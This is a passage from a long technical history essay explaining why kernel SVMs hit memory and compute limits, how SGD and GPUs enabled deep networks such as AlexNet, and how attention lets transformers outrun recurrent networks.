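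The same search has an equivalent form, the dual problem, with one unknown for each training example instead of one for each measurement. Bottou and Lin, in *Support Vector Machine Solvers*, give it as follows. For n examples, find the numbers α₁ to αₙ that maximise

D(α) = Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where every αᵢ lies between 0 and C, and Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ = 0.

The label yᵢ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The kernel K is a function that measures how similar two examples are. The double sum runs over every pair of examples, and the K values for all pairs form the kernel matrix. The formula uses the training data only through the labels and this matrix.

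The first sum rewards large values of α. The double sum reduces the reward when two similar examples of the same class both have a large α, and increases it when two similar examples of opposite classes do. Examples near the border between the classes therefore tend to get the largest values.

In the simplest case, K multiplies the matching measurements of two examples and adds up the products, which gives a flat border. In 1992 Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vapnik replaced this sum with other functions, a step now known as the kernel trick. Suppose one class lies inside a circle and the other outside it. No straight line separates them, but a flat surface does if each point gets an extra measurement, its squared distance from the centre. Some kernels give exactly the result of adding such measurements without computing them. A digit image of 400 pixels has about 1.1 billion products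 of up to four pixels. The kernel (x·z + 1)⁴, where x·z is the simple sum of products, has the same effect as adding all of them as measurements, but takes only about 400 multiplications per pair of images.

After training, the SVM classifies a new example x by the sign of Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b, where b is a threshold. Examples with an α of zero drop out of the sum. The rest are the support vectors, which lie on the edge of the margin, inside it, or on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Deleting all the other examples and retraining would give the same classifier.

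The dual problem also has a single peak, so any method that keeps climbing reaches the best possible value, wherever it starts. Programmers can therefore choose a training method purely by how much time and memory it needs. A neural network's result depends on its random starting weights and on many settings, which made failures like Norvig's hard to interpret. With an SVM, the user chooses a kernel and C, and a program can check whether it has found the optimum.

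### The contest on handwritten digits

For their 1995 comparison, LeCun and colleagues trained the classifiers on MNIST and tested them on 10,000 other digits. LeNet is their series of convolutional networks. The times are for a Sun Sparc 10 workstation.

| Classifier | Errors on new digits | Memory to classify | Time per digit | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of weights | 8.4% | 16 KB | 0.001 s | half a day |
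| LeNet 1 | 1.7% | 12 KB | 0.015 s | 3 days |
| LeNet 4 | 1.1% | 68 KB | 0.03 s | 14 days |
| LeNet 5 | 0.9% | 240 KB | 0.04 s | 20 days |
| SVM | 1.1% | 11 MB | 2 s | 10 days |

The SVM matched LeNet 4 and trained faster. LeCun and colleagues found this remarkable because the SVM had no information about the geometry of images. It would have done just as well if someone had scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, which would have badly hurt a convolutional network's accuracy. LeCun's group had designed LeNet 4 and LeNet 5 through repeated experiments, and had given LeNet 5 distorted copies of the digits as extra training data. A group that had a new kind of data and did not know which network would suit it had good reason to try an SVM first.

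SVMs did well on other tasks too. Hearst, Dumais and colleagues (1998) reported the best results up to then on sorting a collection of Reuters news stories by topic.

The SVM's accuracy required a lot of memory and arithmetic at classification. It stored about 25,000 of the training digits as support vectors and compared every new digit with them, which took 160 times the memory of LeNet 4 and 67 times as long. By 1998 the usual count was 14 million multiply-and-add steps per digit for an SVM and about 400,000 for LeNet 5. Smola's argument that kernel methods suited machines with little computing power therefore applies to training, where the SVM needed half as many days as LeNet 5, but not to classification.

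Researchers soon reduced the computation required. Christopher Burges replaced the support vectors with a much smaller set of artificial examples, which cut the count to 650,000 steps with an error rate of 1.1 per cent. Others improved accuracy by adding shifted copies of the support vectors to the training data. Seven years after the first comparison, *Training invariant support vector machines* (DeCoste and Schölkopf, 2002) reported the lowest error rate on MNIST up to that time, ahead of every neural network, including those LeCun's group had designed for the task.

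In 1995, LeCun and colleagues predicted that trained networks' advantage in speed and memory would become more striking as training databases grew, but they made no such prediction about accuracy.

### The kernel matrix never fitted

The kernel matrix for MNIST's 60,000 digits takes 14.4 GB at Smola's four bytes per entry. The table below applies the same arithmetic to the datasets and computers that Zhang and colleagues chose for each decade.

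| Year | Examples | Memory | Full kernel matrix | Matrix size ÷ memory | Most examples whose matrix would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 100 | 1 KB | 40 KB | 40 | 15 |
| 1980 | 1,000 | 100 KB | 4 MB | 40 | 160 |
| 1990 | 10,000 | 10 MB | 400 MB | 40 | 1,600 |
| 2000 | 10 million | 100 MB | 400 TB | 4 million | 5,000 |
| 2010 | 10 billion | 1 GB | 400 million TB | 400 billion | 16,000 |
| 2020 | 1 trillion | 100 GB | 4 trillion TB | 40 trillion | 160,000 |

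The kernel matrix does not fit in memory in any decade, even if a program uses its symmetry to store only half of it. The 16 MB that Smola mentioned for the 1990s would hold the matrix for 2,000 examples, while even the postal digits of 1989 would have needed 213 MB. Memory was sufficient for kernel methods only on the smallest datasets of the time.

The gap between the size of the kernel matrix and the available memory grew after 1990. Programmers could work around a matrix 40 times larger than memory, but not one millions of times larger. A single B200 GPU could now hold the MNIST matrix twelve times over, but not the matrix for a quarter of a million examples.

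### Paying in arithmetic instead

The first workaround, chunking, relies on the fact that only the support vectors determine the solution. The program trains on a subset that fits in memory and tests the result on all the other examples. It drops the examples in the subset with an α of zero, adds some of the others that violate the margin, and repeats. The matrix then needs to cover only the support vectors, but there can still be too many of them to fit in memory.

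In *Training Support Vector Machines*, Osuna, Freund and Girosi (1997) kept the subset at a fixed size and swapped examples in and out. They trained a face detector on 50,000 image patches, for which the full matrix would have taken 20 GB at eight bytes per entry. Their program used 25 MB. The subset still had to be large enough for all the support vectors, about 1,000 in this case, and they estimated that a computer with 128 MB could handle up to 2,800.

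Platt (1998), in *Sequential Minimal Optimization*, removed that limit by reducing the subset to two examples. Two is the minimum, because the dual problem requires Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ to stay at zero and changing a single α would upset the balance. His method, SMO, repeats three steps:

1. Choose two examples, at least one of which violates the conditions for an optimal solution.
2. Calculate the best new values for their two α's with a short formula, and cut them off at 0 or C if they go beyond the limits.
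3. Update the record of how far the classifier's output is from the correct answer on the other examples.

In the version Bottou and Lin describe, the third step needs two rows of the kernel matrix, which list the similarities between the two chosen examples and all the others. For MNIST these rows take 480 KB. The program can discard them after the step, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of examples rather than to its square.

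SMO's drawback is that it recomputes the same similarities when it returns to an example. Comparing two MNIST images of 784 pixels takes about 1,600 FLOPs, so computing two rows of the similarity matrix takes about 190 million. A typical workstation of the early 1990s, at 10 million FLOP/s, would have needed 19 seconds for one step. If the rows were already in memory, the update would have taken about 0.02 seconds.

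SVM programs therefore cache as many rows as they can. *Making Large-Scale SVM Learning Practical* (Joachims, 1998) described this as a trade-off between memory and training time. Joachims's program, SVMlight, used 80 MB of a workstation's 128 MB of memory for its cache. On a task from Platt's report, it trained in half the time SMO had taken on a computer with a faster clock.

More memory made SVM training faster, but holding the whole matrix in memory would not have made training fast enough. Bottou and Lin note that an efficient program usually finishes training in less time than it would take to compute every entry, because it never needs the similarity between two examples that are not support vectors. They judged programs that compute the full matrix in advance to be uncompetitive. By then, arithmetic limited training more than memory did, and computing just the entries the program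 needed often took more than half the total time.

Platt's method, SMO, also helped SVMs spread. He wrote in 1998 that only a small group of researchers used SVMs, possibly because the training programs were slow and too complex for an average engineer to write. The core of SMO is a page or two of code, and it needs no specialised optimisation software. LIBSVM, a widely used SVM package, builds on it.

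### How training time grows

Platt and Joachims both timed their programs on predicting from census records whether a household earns more than $50,000 a year. They used a Gaussian kernel, which is close to 1 for nearly identical examples and close to 0 for very different ones.

| Households | SMO | SVMlight | Support vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,605 | 16 s | 8 s | 691 |
| 6,414 | 259 s | 121 s | 2,475 |
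| 32,562 | 7,750 s | 3,850 s | 11,572 |

With 20 times as many households, both programs took almost 500 times as long. In the fitted curves, training time grows as the number of examples to the power 2.1. At that rate, training on a million households would have taken about four months on Platt's computer. Training a neural network for a fixed number of passes through the data would take only 20 times as long on 20 times the data, although a larger dataset may also justify a larger network.

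The number of support vectors explains most of this growth. To check that a solution is optimal, a program must compare each of the n examples with each of the S support vectors, which takes n × S comparisons. If S stayed fixed as the dataset grew, the number of comparisons would rise only in proportion to n. But in the census data, S was 43 per cent of the examples at the smallest size and still 36 per cent at the largest.

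Steinwart, in *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines*, proved that for a standard SVM with a Gaussian kernel, the fraction of training examples that become support vectors tends to twice the Bayes risk, the error rate of the best possible classifier, as the dataset grows. If noisy labels cause even the best classifier to get 10 per cent wrong, about 20 per cent of a large dataset will become support vectors. The factor of two arises because every training example the SVM gets wrong becomes a support vector, and roughly as many correctly classified ones must balance them.

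On noisy data S grows in proportion to n, so n × S grows as n². Bottou and Lin conclude that training time grows at least as fast as n² when C is small and n³ when C is large, and that good programs come close to these rates. The trained classifier grows too, because it must keep every support vector to compare with each new example.

Under such a rule, the number of examples that can be used for training grows more slowly than computing power. With an exponent of 2.1, the hundredfold growth in computing power during the 1990s allowed only nine times as many examples, while the typical dataset in Zhang and colleagues' table grew a thousandfold.

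One solution is to give up the kernel trick. A linear SVM, whose border is flat, can merge its support vectors into a single list of weights, so its size does not grow with the number of training examples. Platt trained one on all 32,562 households in 164 seconds, 47 times as fast as with the Gaussian kernel. A linear SVM works well when a flat surface nearly separates the classes, but it lacks the curved borders that made SVMs competitive on digits.

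Bottou and Lin call learning small-scale when it is limited by the number of examples and large-scale when it is limited by computing time. Kernel SVMs did best on small-scale, or data-limited, problems. A researcher with 5,000 examples could find the exact optimum and benefit from the wide margin. With 10 million examples, an approximate method that could process all of them might do better than an exact one that could handle only a fraction, as Bottou and LeCun argued in 2004.

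### Eight million digits

In *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines using Selective Sampling*, Loosli, Canu and Bottou (2007) trained an SVM on 8.1 million digits, far beyond the usual limits, with a single processor. They used LASVM (Bordes, Ertekin and colleagues, 2005), which takes the examples one at a time and keeps only those that look like support vectors, so it never has to revisit the whole dataset.

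The full kernel matrix would have taken 262 TB. Loosli and colleagues used a 6.5 GB cache, enough for about one entry in 40,000, and 1.2 GB for the digits and the data needed to generate them. They still reported state-of-the-art accuracy, so the size of the kernel matrix did not rule out training on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

Digits are an unusually favourable case, however. LeCun and colleagues estimated that people misread only 0.2 per cent of MNIST, so by Steinwart's result a very large digit dataset should need few support vectors. On noisy data, such as records of ad clicks, the support vectors would probably have filled the memory long before the eight-millionth example. The 8.1 million digits also needed no new labelling, because Loosli and colleagues had made them by slightly deforming the 60,000 MNIST digits.

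Neural networks could use the same trick with less added memory and computation. When LeCun's group added 540,000 distorted digits to MNIST in 1998, LeNet 5's error rate fell from 0.95 to 0.8 per cent. The network still had 60,000 parameters, and training took no longer because the group kept the total number of digits processed the same.

### Approximate kernels and their revival

Many researchers have tried to keep the kernel without storing the full matrix. The Nyström method picks a few thousand representative examples, or landmarks, and computes only the similarities between them and all the other examples. It then estimates the similarity of any two examples from their similarities to the landmarks. For a million examples and 10,000 landmarks, this reduces storage from 4 TB to 40 GB. Bottou and Lin warned that such approximations are hard to combine with the savings that come from having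 few support vectors.

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed random features in 2007. For a Gaussian kernel, the program computes a randomly weighted sum of an example's measurements, adds a random shift and takes the cosine. It repeats this thousands of times with different random numbers to produce a list of features. Multiplying two examples' lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives approximately their kernel value. A linear model can then learn from the lists, and its size no longer depends on the number of examples. But halving the approximation error takes about four times as many features. The design resembles Rosenblatt's Mark I, which also trained only its last layer.

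Modern hardware suits these methods. *Recipe for Fast Large-scale SVM Training* (Glasmachers, 2022) describes a program that computes an approximate kernel table in advance, keeps it in a server's large main memory and shares the arithmetic among several GPUs. The program cut training from hours or days to minutes. Like the caches of the 1990s, it uses memory to avoid repeating arithmetic.

Mikhail Belkin and his colleagues adapted SGD to kernel methods so that each step uses a GPU's full capacity. In 2019 Siyuan Ma and Belkin trained a kernel machine on the 1.3 million ImageNet images in under an hour on one GPU. But its inputs were features that a neural network had already learned from images, rather than raw pixels.

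Kernel methods that start from pixels still trail neural networks. In 2023 Ben Adlam and colleagues at Google spread the computation of a kernel matrix over many GPUs and trained on up to five million examples. They used kernels derived from the mathematics of very wide neural networks, which are more accurate on images than Gaussian kernels but take far more computation. Their best accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, was 91.2 per cent, a record for a pure kernel method. The best neural networks exceed 99 per cent, though they first train on larger collections of other images.

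The gap probably exists because an ordinary kernel is fixed before training, so it cannot learn which combinations of pixels matter. Belkin's group has tried to remove this limitation too. Its recursive feature machine trains a kernel model, measures which inputs affect the predictions most, gives those inputs more weight in the kernel, and trains again.

The method works best on tabular data, such as customer records or laboratory measurements, where the columns already have a meaning. In 2025 Daniel Beaglehole, Belkin and colleagues compared a version called xRFM with 31 other methods. It came first across 100 regression datasets and was competitive with the best methods across 200 classification datasets. xRFM splits the data with a decision tree and then trains a separate kernel machine on each part, so no kernel matrix has to cover the whole dataset.

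## Why did neural networks return between 2006 and 2012?

In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto showed how to prepare a network with many layers by training one layer at a time, and interest in neural networks began to recover. In 2012 a network from the same group won the leading image-recognition contest, with an error rate almost eleven percentage points below the runner-up's. By then researchers had GPUs that were easier to program, more than a million labelled photographs and several new training techniques. The 2012 network still learned by backpropagation and SGD, as LeCun's postal-code reader had in 1989.

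### What SGD keeps in memory

At each step of SGD, the program reads a small batch of examples from disk, runs the forward and backward passes on them, updates the parameters and discards the batch. The machine needs memory for the parameters, the batch and the batch's intermediate results. None of these grows with the dataset, so a dataset ten times larger needs a bigger disk and more time per pass through the data, but no more memory.

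For example, a linear SVM that sorts 781,265 documents by topic using 47,152 features has 189 KB of parameters at four bytes each. SGD can train it with little more than that in memory, whereas a full kernel matrix for the same documents would take 2.4 TB.

Plain gradient descent averages the correction over all the training examples before it changes any parameter, so each step reduces the error on the whole training set. SGD is less precise because it takes each correction from one or a few examples, and the correction often points partly the wrong way. It therefore gets near the best fit quickly but needs many more steps to get much nearer. Ukhanova (2018), in *The NeurIPS 2018 Test of Time Award*, writes that people who had trained neural networks knew how easily SGD scaled to large datasets. But because it converged so slowly, it was unclear whether it could solve the scaling problem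 of SVMs.

### Why a poor optimiser can be a good learner

In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, worked out when this imprecision matters. Their analysis compares four predictors:

- f₀ is the best predictor possible.
- f₁ is the best one in the family the researcher has chosen, such as all linear classifiers.
- f₂ is the member of that family that fits the n training examples best.
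- f₃ is the one the program returns when it stops.

If E(f) is the average error of f on new examples, the error that better learning could remove is

E(f₃) − E(f₀) = [E(f₁) − E(f₀)] + [E(f₂) − E(f₁)] + [E(f₃) − E(f₂)]

The three brackets are the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors. A spam filter that only counts words has an approximation error because word order sometimes matters. It has an estimation error because its training emails are only a sample, and an optimisation error if training stops early.

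A wider family of predictors reduces the approximation error but raises the estimation error and the training time. More examples reduce the estimation error but take longer to process. Stopping training sooner saves time but leaves a larger optimisation error.

Training is limited by a maximum number of examples and a maximum training time. In small-scale learning, the examples run out first, so the program may as well train to the exact optimum. In large-scale learning, time runs out first, so fitting more exactly leaves less time to process more examples.

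Bottou and Bousquet calculated how long four training methods would take. In the table, d is the number of parameters and ρ is how far the training error may remain above its minimum. The last column gives the time needed to reduce the sum of the estimation and optimisation errors to about ε. The number κ measures how unevenly the training error curves in different directions, and greater unevenness makes optimisation harder. The number ν measures the noise in the corrections from single examples. The exponent α, between ½ and 1, describes how fast the estimation error falls as examples are added. Second-order methods also use the curvature to choose each step. All entries omit constant factors.

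| Method | Cost of one step | Steps to reach ρ | Time to reach ρ | Time to reach ε on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | nd | κ log(1/ρ) | ndκ log(1/ρ) | (d²κ / ε^(1/α)) log²(1/ε) |
| Second-order gradient descent | d² + nd | log log(1/ρ) | (d² + nd) log log(1/ρ) | (d² / ε^(1/α)) log(1/ε) log log(1/ε) |
| SGD | d | νκ²/ρ | dνκ²/ρ | dνκ²/ε |
| Second-order SGD | d² | ν/ρ | d²ν/ρ | d²ν/ε |

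SGD is a poor optimiser. Gradient descent needs only twice as many steps to reach ρ = 0.0001 as to reach ρ = 0.01, while SGD needs a hundred times as many.

When the goal is low error on new examples, SGD can instead be faster than gradient descent. Suppose α is ½ and the researcher wants an ε ten times smaller. The estimation error falls so slowly that this takes about 100 times as many examples. Gradient descent uses all of them in every step, so its total time also grows about 100-fold. The time for an SGD step does not depend on n, and SGD's total time grows only tenfold.

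The training error is only an estimate of the error on new examples. If the sample is too small to estimate that error to within one percentage point, minimizing the training error to within a hundredth of a point is wasted work. SGD stops tuning early and uses the time to train on new examples.

Bottou and Bousquet's result assumes a fixed family of predictors that are linear in their parameters, and a training error with a single minimum. Neural networks satisfy neither assumption. The formulas are also upper bounds for very large problems, and the constants they omit can determine which method is faster in practice. For example, SGD's time contains κ², while gradient descent's contains κ. Theorists still use the framework, and *Minimax Excess Risk of First-Order Methods* (2023) describes the need to count optimisation error as commonly accepted.

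Bottou and Bousquet tested the idea on the 781,265 documents in a longer 2011 version of *The Tradeoffs of Large-Scale Learning*. Training the linear SVM took 23,642 seconds with SVMlight, from 1998, 66 seconds with SVMperf, Joachims's later program for linear SVMs, and 1.4 seconds with SGD. All three got about 6 per cent of the test documents wrong. SGD was 47 times as fast as SVMperf, which is the fair comparison, and about 17,000 times as fast as SVMlight.

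With a slightly different error measure, SGD took 2.3 seconds and TRON, a second-order method, took 30 seconds. TRON could match the best possible fit to ten digits in under a minute, a precision SGD could not reach. But the error on the test documents had stopped falling long before TRON overtook SGD.

A further experiment showed the tradeoff. With only one second to train, a conjugate-gradient method, which uses every example at each step, did much better on a random 30,000 documents than on all of them. SGD reached the same test performance sooner on the full set, without the need to choose a subset size.

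Bottou and Bousquet's analysis sets limits on examples and time, but not on memory. The summary of a 2007 tutorial with the same title as their paper, *The Tradeoffs of Large-scale Learning*, describes computing time as the bottleneck because networked computers had made data cheap to collect. Smola recommends methods like SGD because they need little memory, while Bottou and Bousquet recommend them because they do little arithmetic on each example. Since both arguments favour SGD, its success doesn't show which resource was scarcer.

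### The first results on GPUs

SGD is hard to speed up with many processors because each correction depends on the one before, so the parallel work has to happen within a single step. Until 2007, programmers who wanted a GPU to do this work had to express the calculation as drawing operations. Then NVIDIA released CUDA, which let them write programs for its GPUs in a language similar to C.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used CUDA to train deep belief networks, which Hinton's group had introduced in 2006. Each layer learns, without labels, to reconstruct its input, and the next layer is then trained on its output. Published networks of this type had about 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters, and Raina's team wanted to train networks with 100 million.

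Their graphics card, an NVIDIA GTX 280, had 1 GB of memory, and copying data to it from the computer's main memory was slow. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took 20 milliseconds, with only 0.5% of that time spent on arithmetic. They kept all the parameters on the card, where 100 million take up 400 MB, and copied the training examples over in large chunks, which the card processed in batches of 192. This works only for methods whose memory needs don't grow with the dataset.

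They timed how long one layer took to process a million examples, and compared the GPU with a dual-core processor running highly optimised software:

| Weights in the layer | Dual-core processor | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 497 s | 39 s | 13 |
| 4.2 million | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16 |
| 37 million | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68 |
| 45 million | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 73 |

Raina and colleagues attribute the higher speed-ups to the size of the matrices, which large GPUs can divide more efficiently among their processors. But when the number of weights rose 11-fold, from 4.2 to 45 million, the GPU's running time grew 9-fold and the ordinary processor's grew 42-fold. Most of the increase in speed-up from 16-fold to 73-fold therefore came from the ordinary processor slowing down. They measured only speed, not whether the larger networks recognised anything better.

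Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, tested whether ordinary backpropagation really fails to train accurate deep networks or just needs more training time. Their networks had no shared weights and no layer-by-layer pretraining, and they used SGD to update the weights after every digit. To avoid overfitting, they rotated, stretched and warped all 60,000 MNIST digits anew before each pass, so the same image rarely appeared twice.

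The best network had five layers between input and output and 12.1 million weights. It got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, or 0.35 per cent. The previous record, 0.39 per cent, belonged to a convolutional network whose designers had pretrained each layer separately. Training took 114.5 hours on a GTX 280 GPU, which ran backpropagation 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Without the GPU, it would have taken about six months. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms.

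The card's memory bandwidth probably mattered more than its arithmetic speed. Cireşan and colleagues report up to 5 billion weight corrections per second, which at six FLOPs each is 30 billion FLOP/s, or about 3 per cent of the card's peak. If the card reads each four-byte weight three times and writes it once per digit, that rate requires 80 GB/s of memory traffic, close to the 100 GB/s that Raina's team gives for the GTX 280's memory. Correcting the weights after every example means multiplying matrices by single vectors, and memory bandwidth limits the speed of that work. It limited CPUs too, because neither the 50 MB of digits nor the 48 MB of weights fitted in their caches.

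### AlexNet

In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, began building a much larger collection of photographs, called ImageNet. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, her group first estimated that labelling would take more than 18 years. Workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, finished in two. ImageNet had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. From 2010 Li's group ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a system's five best guesses.

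*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described what is now known as AlexNet, a convolutional network with eight layers of weights and 60 million parameters. The ImageNet contest entry averaged the predictions of seven networks and had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. A single network got 18.2 per cent, so most of the lead did not depend on averaging.

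Memory capacity limited the size of the network. It ran on two NVIDIA GTX 580 graphics cards with 3 GB each, and took about 2 GB on each card. The parameters, their corrections and a running average of earlier corrections would have needed only 720 MB in total. Much of the rest presumably held intermediate results for the 128 photographs in each batch. The photographs came from disk. A batch takes 77 MB on the card, while the whole training set, uncompressed, would take about 236 GB.

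Krizhevsky and colleagues put half the neurons of each layer on each of two graphics cards, and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers to limit traffic. This network's error rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card network with half as many neurons in most of its convolutional layers. The two-card network also took slightly less time to train.

Computing speed was also a constraint. Training AlexNet took five to six days for about 90 passes through the images. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* estimates the total at 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. At their peak of 1.6 TFLOP/s each, the two cards would have finished in two and a third days, so they averaged about 40 per cent of peak speed.

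This was a far better use of the hardware than Cireşan's 3 per cent, partly because of the batches and convolutions. A convolutional layer reuses its weights across the image, so it does a lot of arithmetic for every byte it reads. In the version of AlexNet that Dive into Deep Learning analyses, the convolutional layers have 8 per cent of the parameters and do 95 per cent of the arithmetic. Even in the remaining layers, a batch of 128 raises the intensity of the forward pass from about 0.5 FLOP per byte to about 60, well above the GTX 580's ridge point of 8.

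The network also had too little training data. With 50 parameters for every training image, it overfitted badly without countermeasures. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on random crops and mirror images of the photographs, which multiplied the number of distinct training images by 2,048, although the copies were very similar. Without these extra images, they would have had to use a much smaller network. Dropout, which switched off a random half of the neurons in two of the layers at each step, also reduced overfitting but roughly doubled the number of training steps.

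More computation made up for some of the missing data, and a second GPU made up for missing memory. Compute, data and memory all limited the result at once, and Krizhevsky and colleagues expected to improve it simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

### Data, hardware or techniques?

The techniques probably deserve part of the credit. Krizhevsky's team ranked the rectified linear unit (ReLU) as the most important new feature of their design. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so when active it passes the whole error signal back, unlike a sigmoid. In a test on small photographs, a network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times as fast as one with the S-shaped neurons common at the time. If the same ratio held for AlexNet, training it without ReLUs would have taken about a month.

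The other measured gains were smaller. Rescaling the outputs of neighbouring neurons reduced the error rate by 1.2 percentage points, and changing how the network summarised small regions of the image reduced it by 0.3. A single AlexNet beat the runner-up by eight points. According to Understanding AI, its architecture differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, except that AlexNet had 60 million parameters where LeCun's had 60,000. Neither Cireşan's record-setting network nor AlexNet used layer-by-layer pretraining, the technique that had started the revival in 2006.

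There is a strong case that better hardware helped bring neural networks back, but it is easy to exaggerate. Understanding AI reports that two GPUs trained AlexNet hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have. The figures in Dive into Deep Learning imply a smaller gap. It lists 0.2 TFLOP/s and 20 GB/s of memory bandwidth for a quad-core processor of the time, and 1.6 TFLOP/s and 192 GB/s for each GPU, so two GPUs had 16 times the arithmetic speed and 19 times the bandwidth. Even at peak speed, the processor would have needed 38 days for one training run, and in practice longer. A researcher could have trained one AlexNet that way, but would have managed fewer than ten runs a year, compared with more than sixty on the GPUs. Google also trained a very large network on a cluster of ordinary computers in the same period, so GPUs were not the only option.

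GPUs also sped up SVMs, as Raina and colleagues point out, but kernel methods gained less than neural networks did. At the growth rate that Platt and Joachims measured, a 40-fold speed-up lets an SVM train on about six times as many examples in the same time, while a neural network can train on 40 times as many. The later success of neural networks on GPUs is a common example of what Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery, in which ideas succeed because they suit the available machines.

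In a 2017 epilogue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky and his colleagues gave much of the credit to the researchers who had spent years developing convolutional networks, but called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". Their experiments support this to some extent. A network with one extra layer, trained first on 15 million ImageNet photographs and then on the contest's images, had an error rate of 16.6 per cent, compared with 18.2 per cent for the smaller network trained only on the contest's images. The extra layer may explain part of the improvement.

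The dataset helped other methods little, however. SVM-based systems won the contest in 2010 and 2011, and Li considered both gains slight. The error rate was 28.2 per cent for the 2010 winner and 26.2 per cent for the 2012 runner-up, which had the same kind of training data and two more years of work. These systems trained their classifiers on features that people had designed, so more photographs could improve the classifiers but not the features.

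ImageNet also gave the networks a task on which they could show a large advantage. Cireşan's group already had GPUs, deep networks and artificially enlarged data in 2010, but it improved the MNIST record by only four digits in 10,000. On ImageNet's photographs, the older methods still failed a quarter of the time, which left much more room for improvement.

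## Why did transformers replace recurrent networks?

AlexNet took photographs of a fixed size, and its convolutional layers could process every part of a photograph at once. Text has an order and no fixed length. Until 2017, most networks for text and speech were recurrent, so they read one token after another. Transformers process all the tokens of a text at once, and within a few years they replaced recurrent networks in most language tasks.

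### Why a recurrent network leaves a GPU idle

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a list of perhaps 512 numbers that summarises what it has read so far. For each token it computes

hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

Here xₜ is the list of numbers that represents token t, hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous token, W and U are matrices of parameters, and f is a simple curved function. The state after the 50th token depends on the state after the 49th, so the chip must finish computing the 49th state before it can start on the 50th. With 512 numbers per list, each step takes about a million FLOPs, which, as with LeCun's 1989 network, is far too little to keep a large GPU busy.

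Programmers therefore ran many sentences in parallel, so that each step multiplied W by a whole batch of states. But backpropagation needs the states from every step, so fewer sentences fit in memory at once when they are long. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) gives this memory limit as the reason that waiting between steps matters most on long sequences.

The formulas in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) give a recurrent language model with 24 billion parameters an arithmetic intensity of only 0.27 FLOP per byte when it trains on one sequence at a time, because the chip rereads the parameters at every step. The model must train on about 64 sequences at once to reach 17.4, the ridge point of the paper's reference accelerator. A convolutional network for images reaches 14.5 with a single image. Hestness and colleagues advised chip makers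 to build accelerators with much more memory and larger caches for recurrent networks.

Recurrent networks were also hard to train on long texts, whatever the hardware, because the error signal has to travel back through every step. Training on 50 tokens is like training a 50-layer network, and the signal can fade as it does in deep networks with sigmoid activations.

### How attention works

Attention lets each position in a sequence use information directly from the others. Translation networks already combined attention with recurrence, and Vaswani and colleagues' transformer removed the recurrence.

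For each token, the network multiplies the token's vector by three matrices of learned parameters to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with every key by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A high total means that the other token is relevant. The token's output is an average of all the values, weighted by relevance. For all tokens at once, the formula is

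Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score in a row and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Without the division by √d, long keys would produce large scores, softmax would give nearly all the weight to one token, and the error signal would almost vanish.

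Suppose a network is processing "it" in "The cat slept because it was tired". For simplicity, this example uses only three of the words. The query for "it" is (1, 0, 1, 0), so its dimension d is 4 and √d is 2.

| Token | Key | Query × key | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) | (6.65, 0) |
| slept | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 10) | (0, 0.90) |
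| it | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (2, 2) | (0.49, 0.49) |

The output for "it" is the sum of the last column, (7.14, 1.39), which is mostly the value for "cat". A real transformer does this many times in parallel with different matrices. Each copy is called a head, and the 2017 base model had eight per layer. Transformers also add a signal for each token's position, because the formula ignores word order.

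No token's output depends on another token's output from the same layer, so the chip can compute them all together. A text of 1,000 tokens passes through each parameter matrix as a batch of 1,000 vectors. By the earlier estimate, a B200 becomes compute-limited at about 300 vectors, so a single text of that length can be enough. When a model learns to predict the next token, the program sets the attention scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. One pass then trains the model on every position.

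### The 2017 comparison

Vaswani and colleagues compared layer types by how much arithmetic they do, how many steps must run one after another, and how many steps a signal takes between the two most distant tokens. In the table, n is the number of tokens, d is the length of each token's vector, and k is the number of neighbouring tokens that a convolution combines. The last two columns apply the formulas to d = 512 and k = 3.

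| Layer | Operations | Steps in sequence | Longest path | Operations, 50 tokens | Operations, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n²d | 1 | 1 | 1.3 million | 5.1 trillion |
| Recurrent | nd² | n | n | 13 million | 26 billion |
| Convolutional | knd² | 1 | logₖ n | 39 million | 79 billion |

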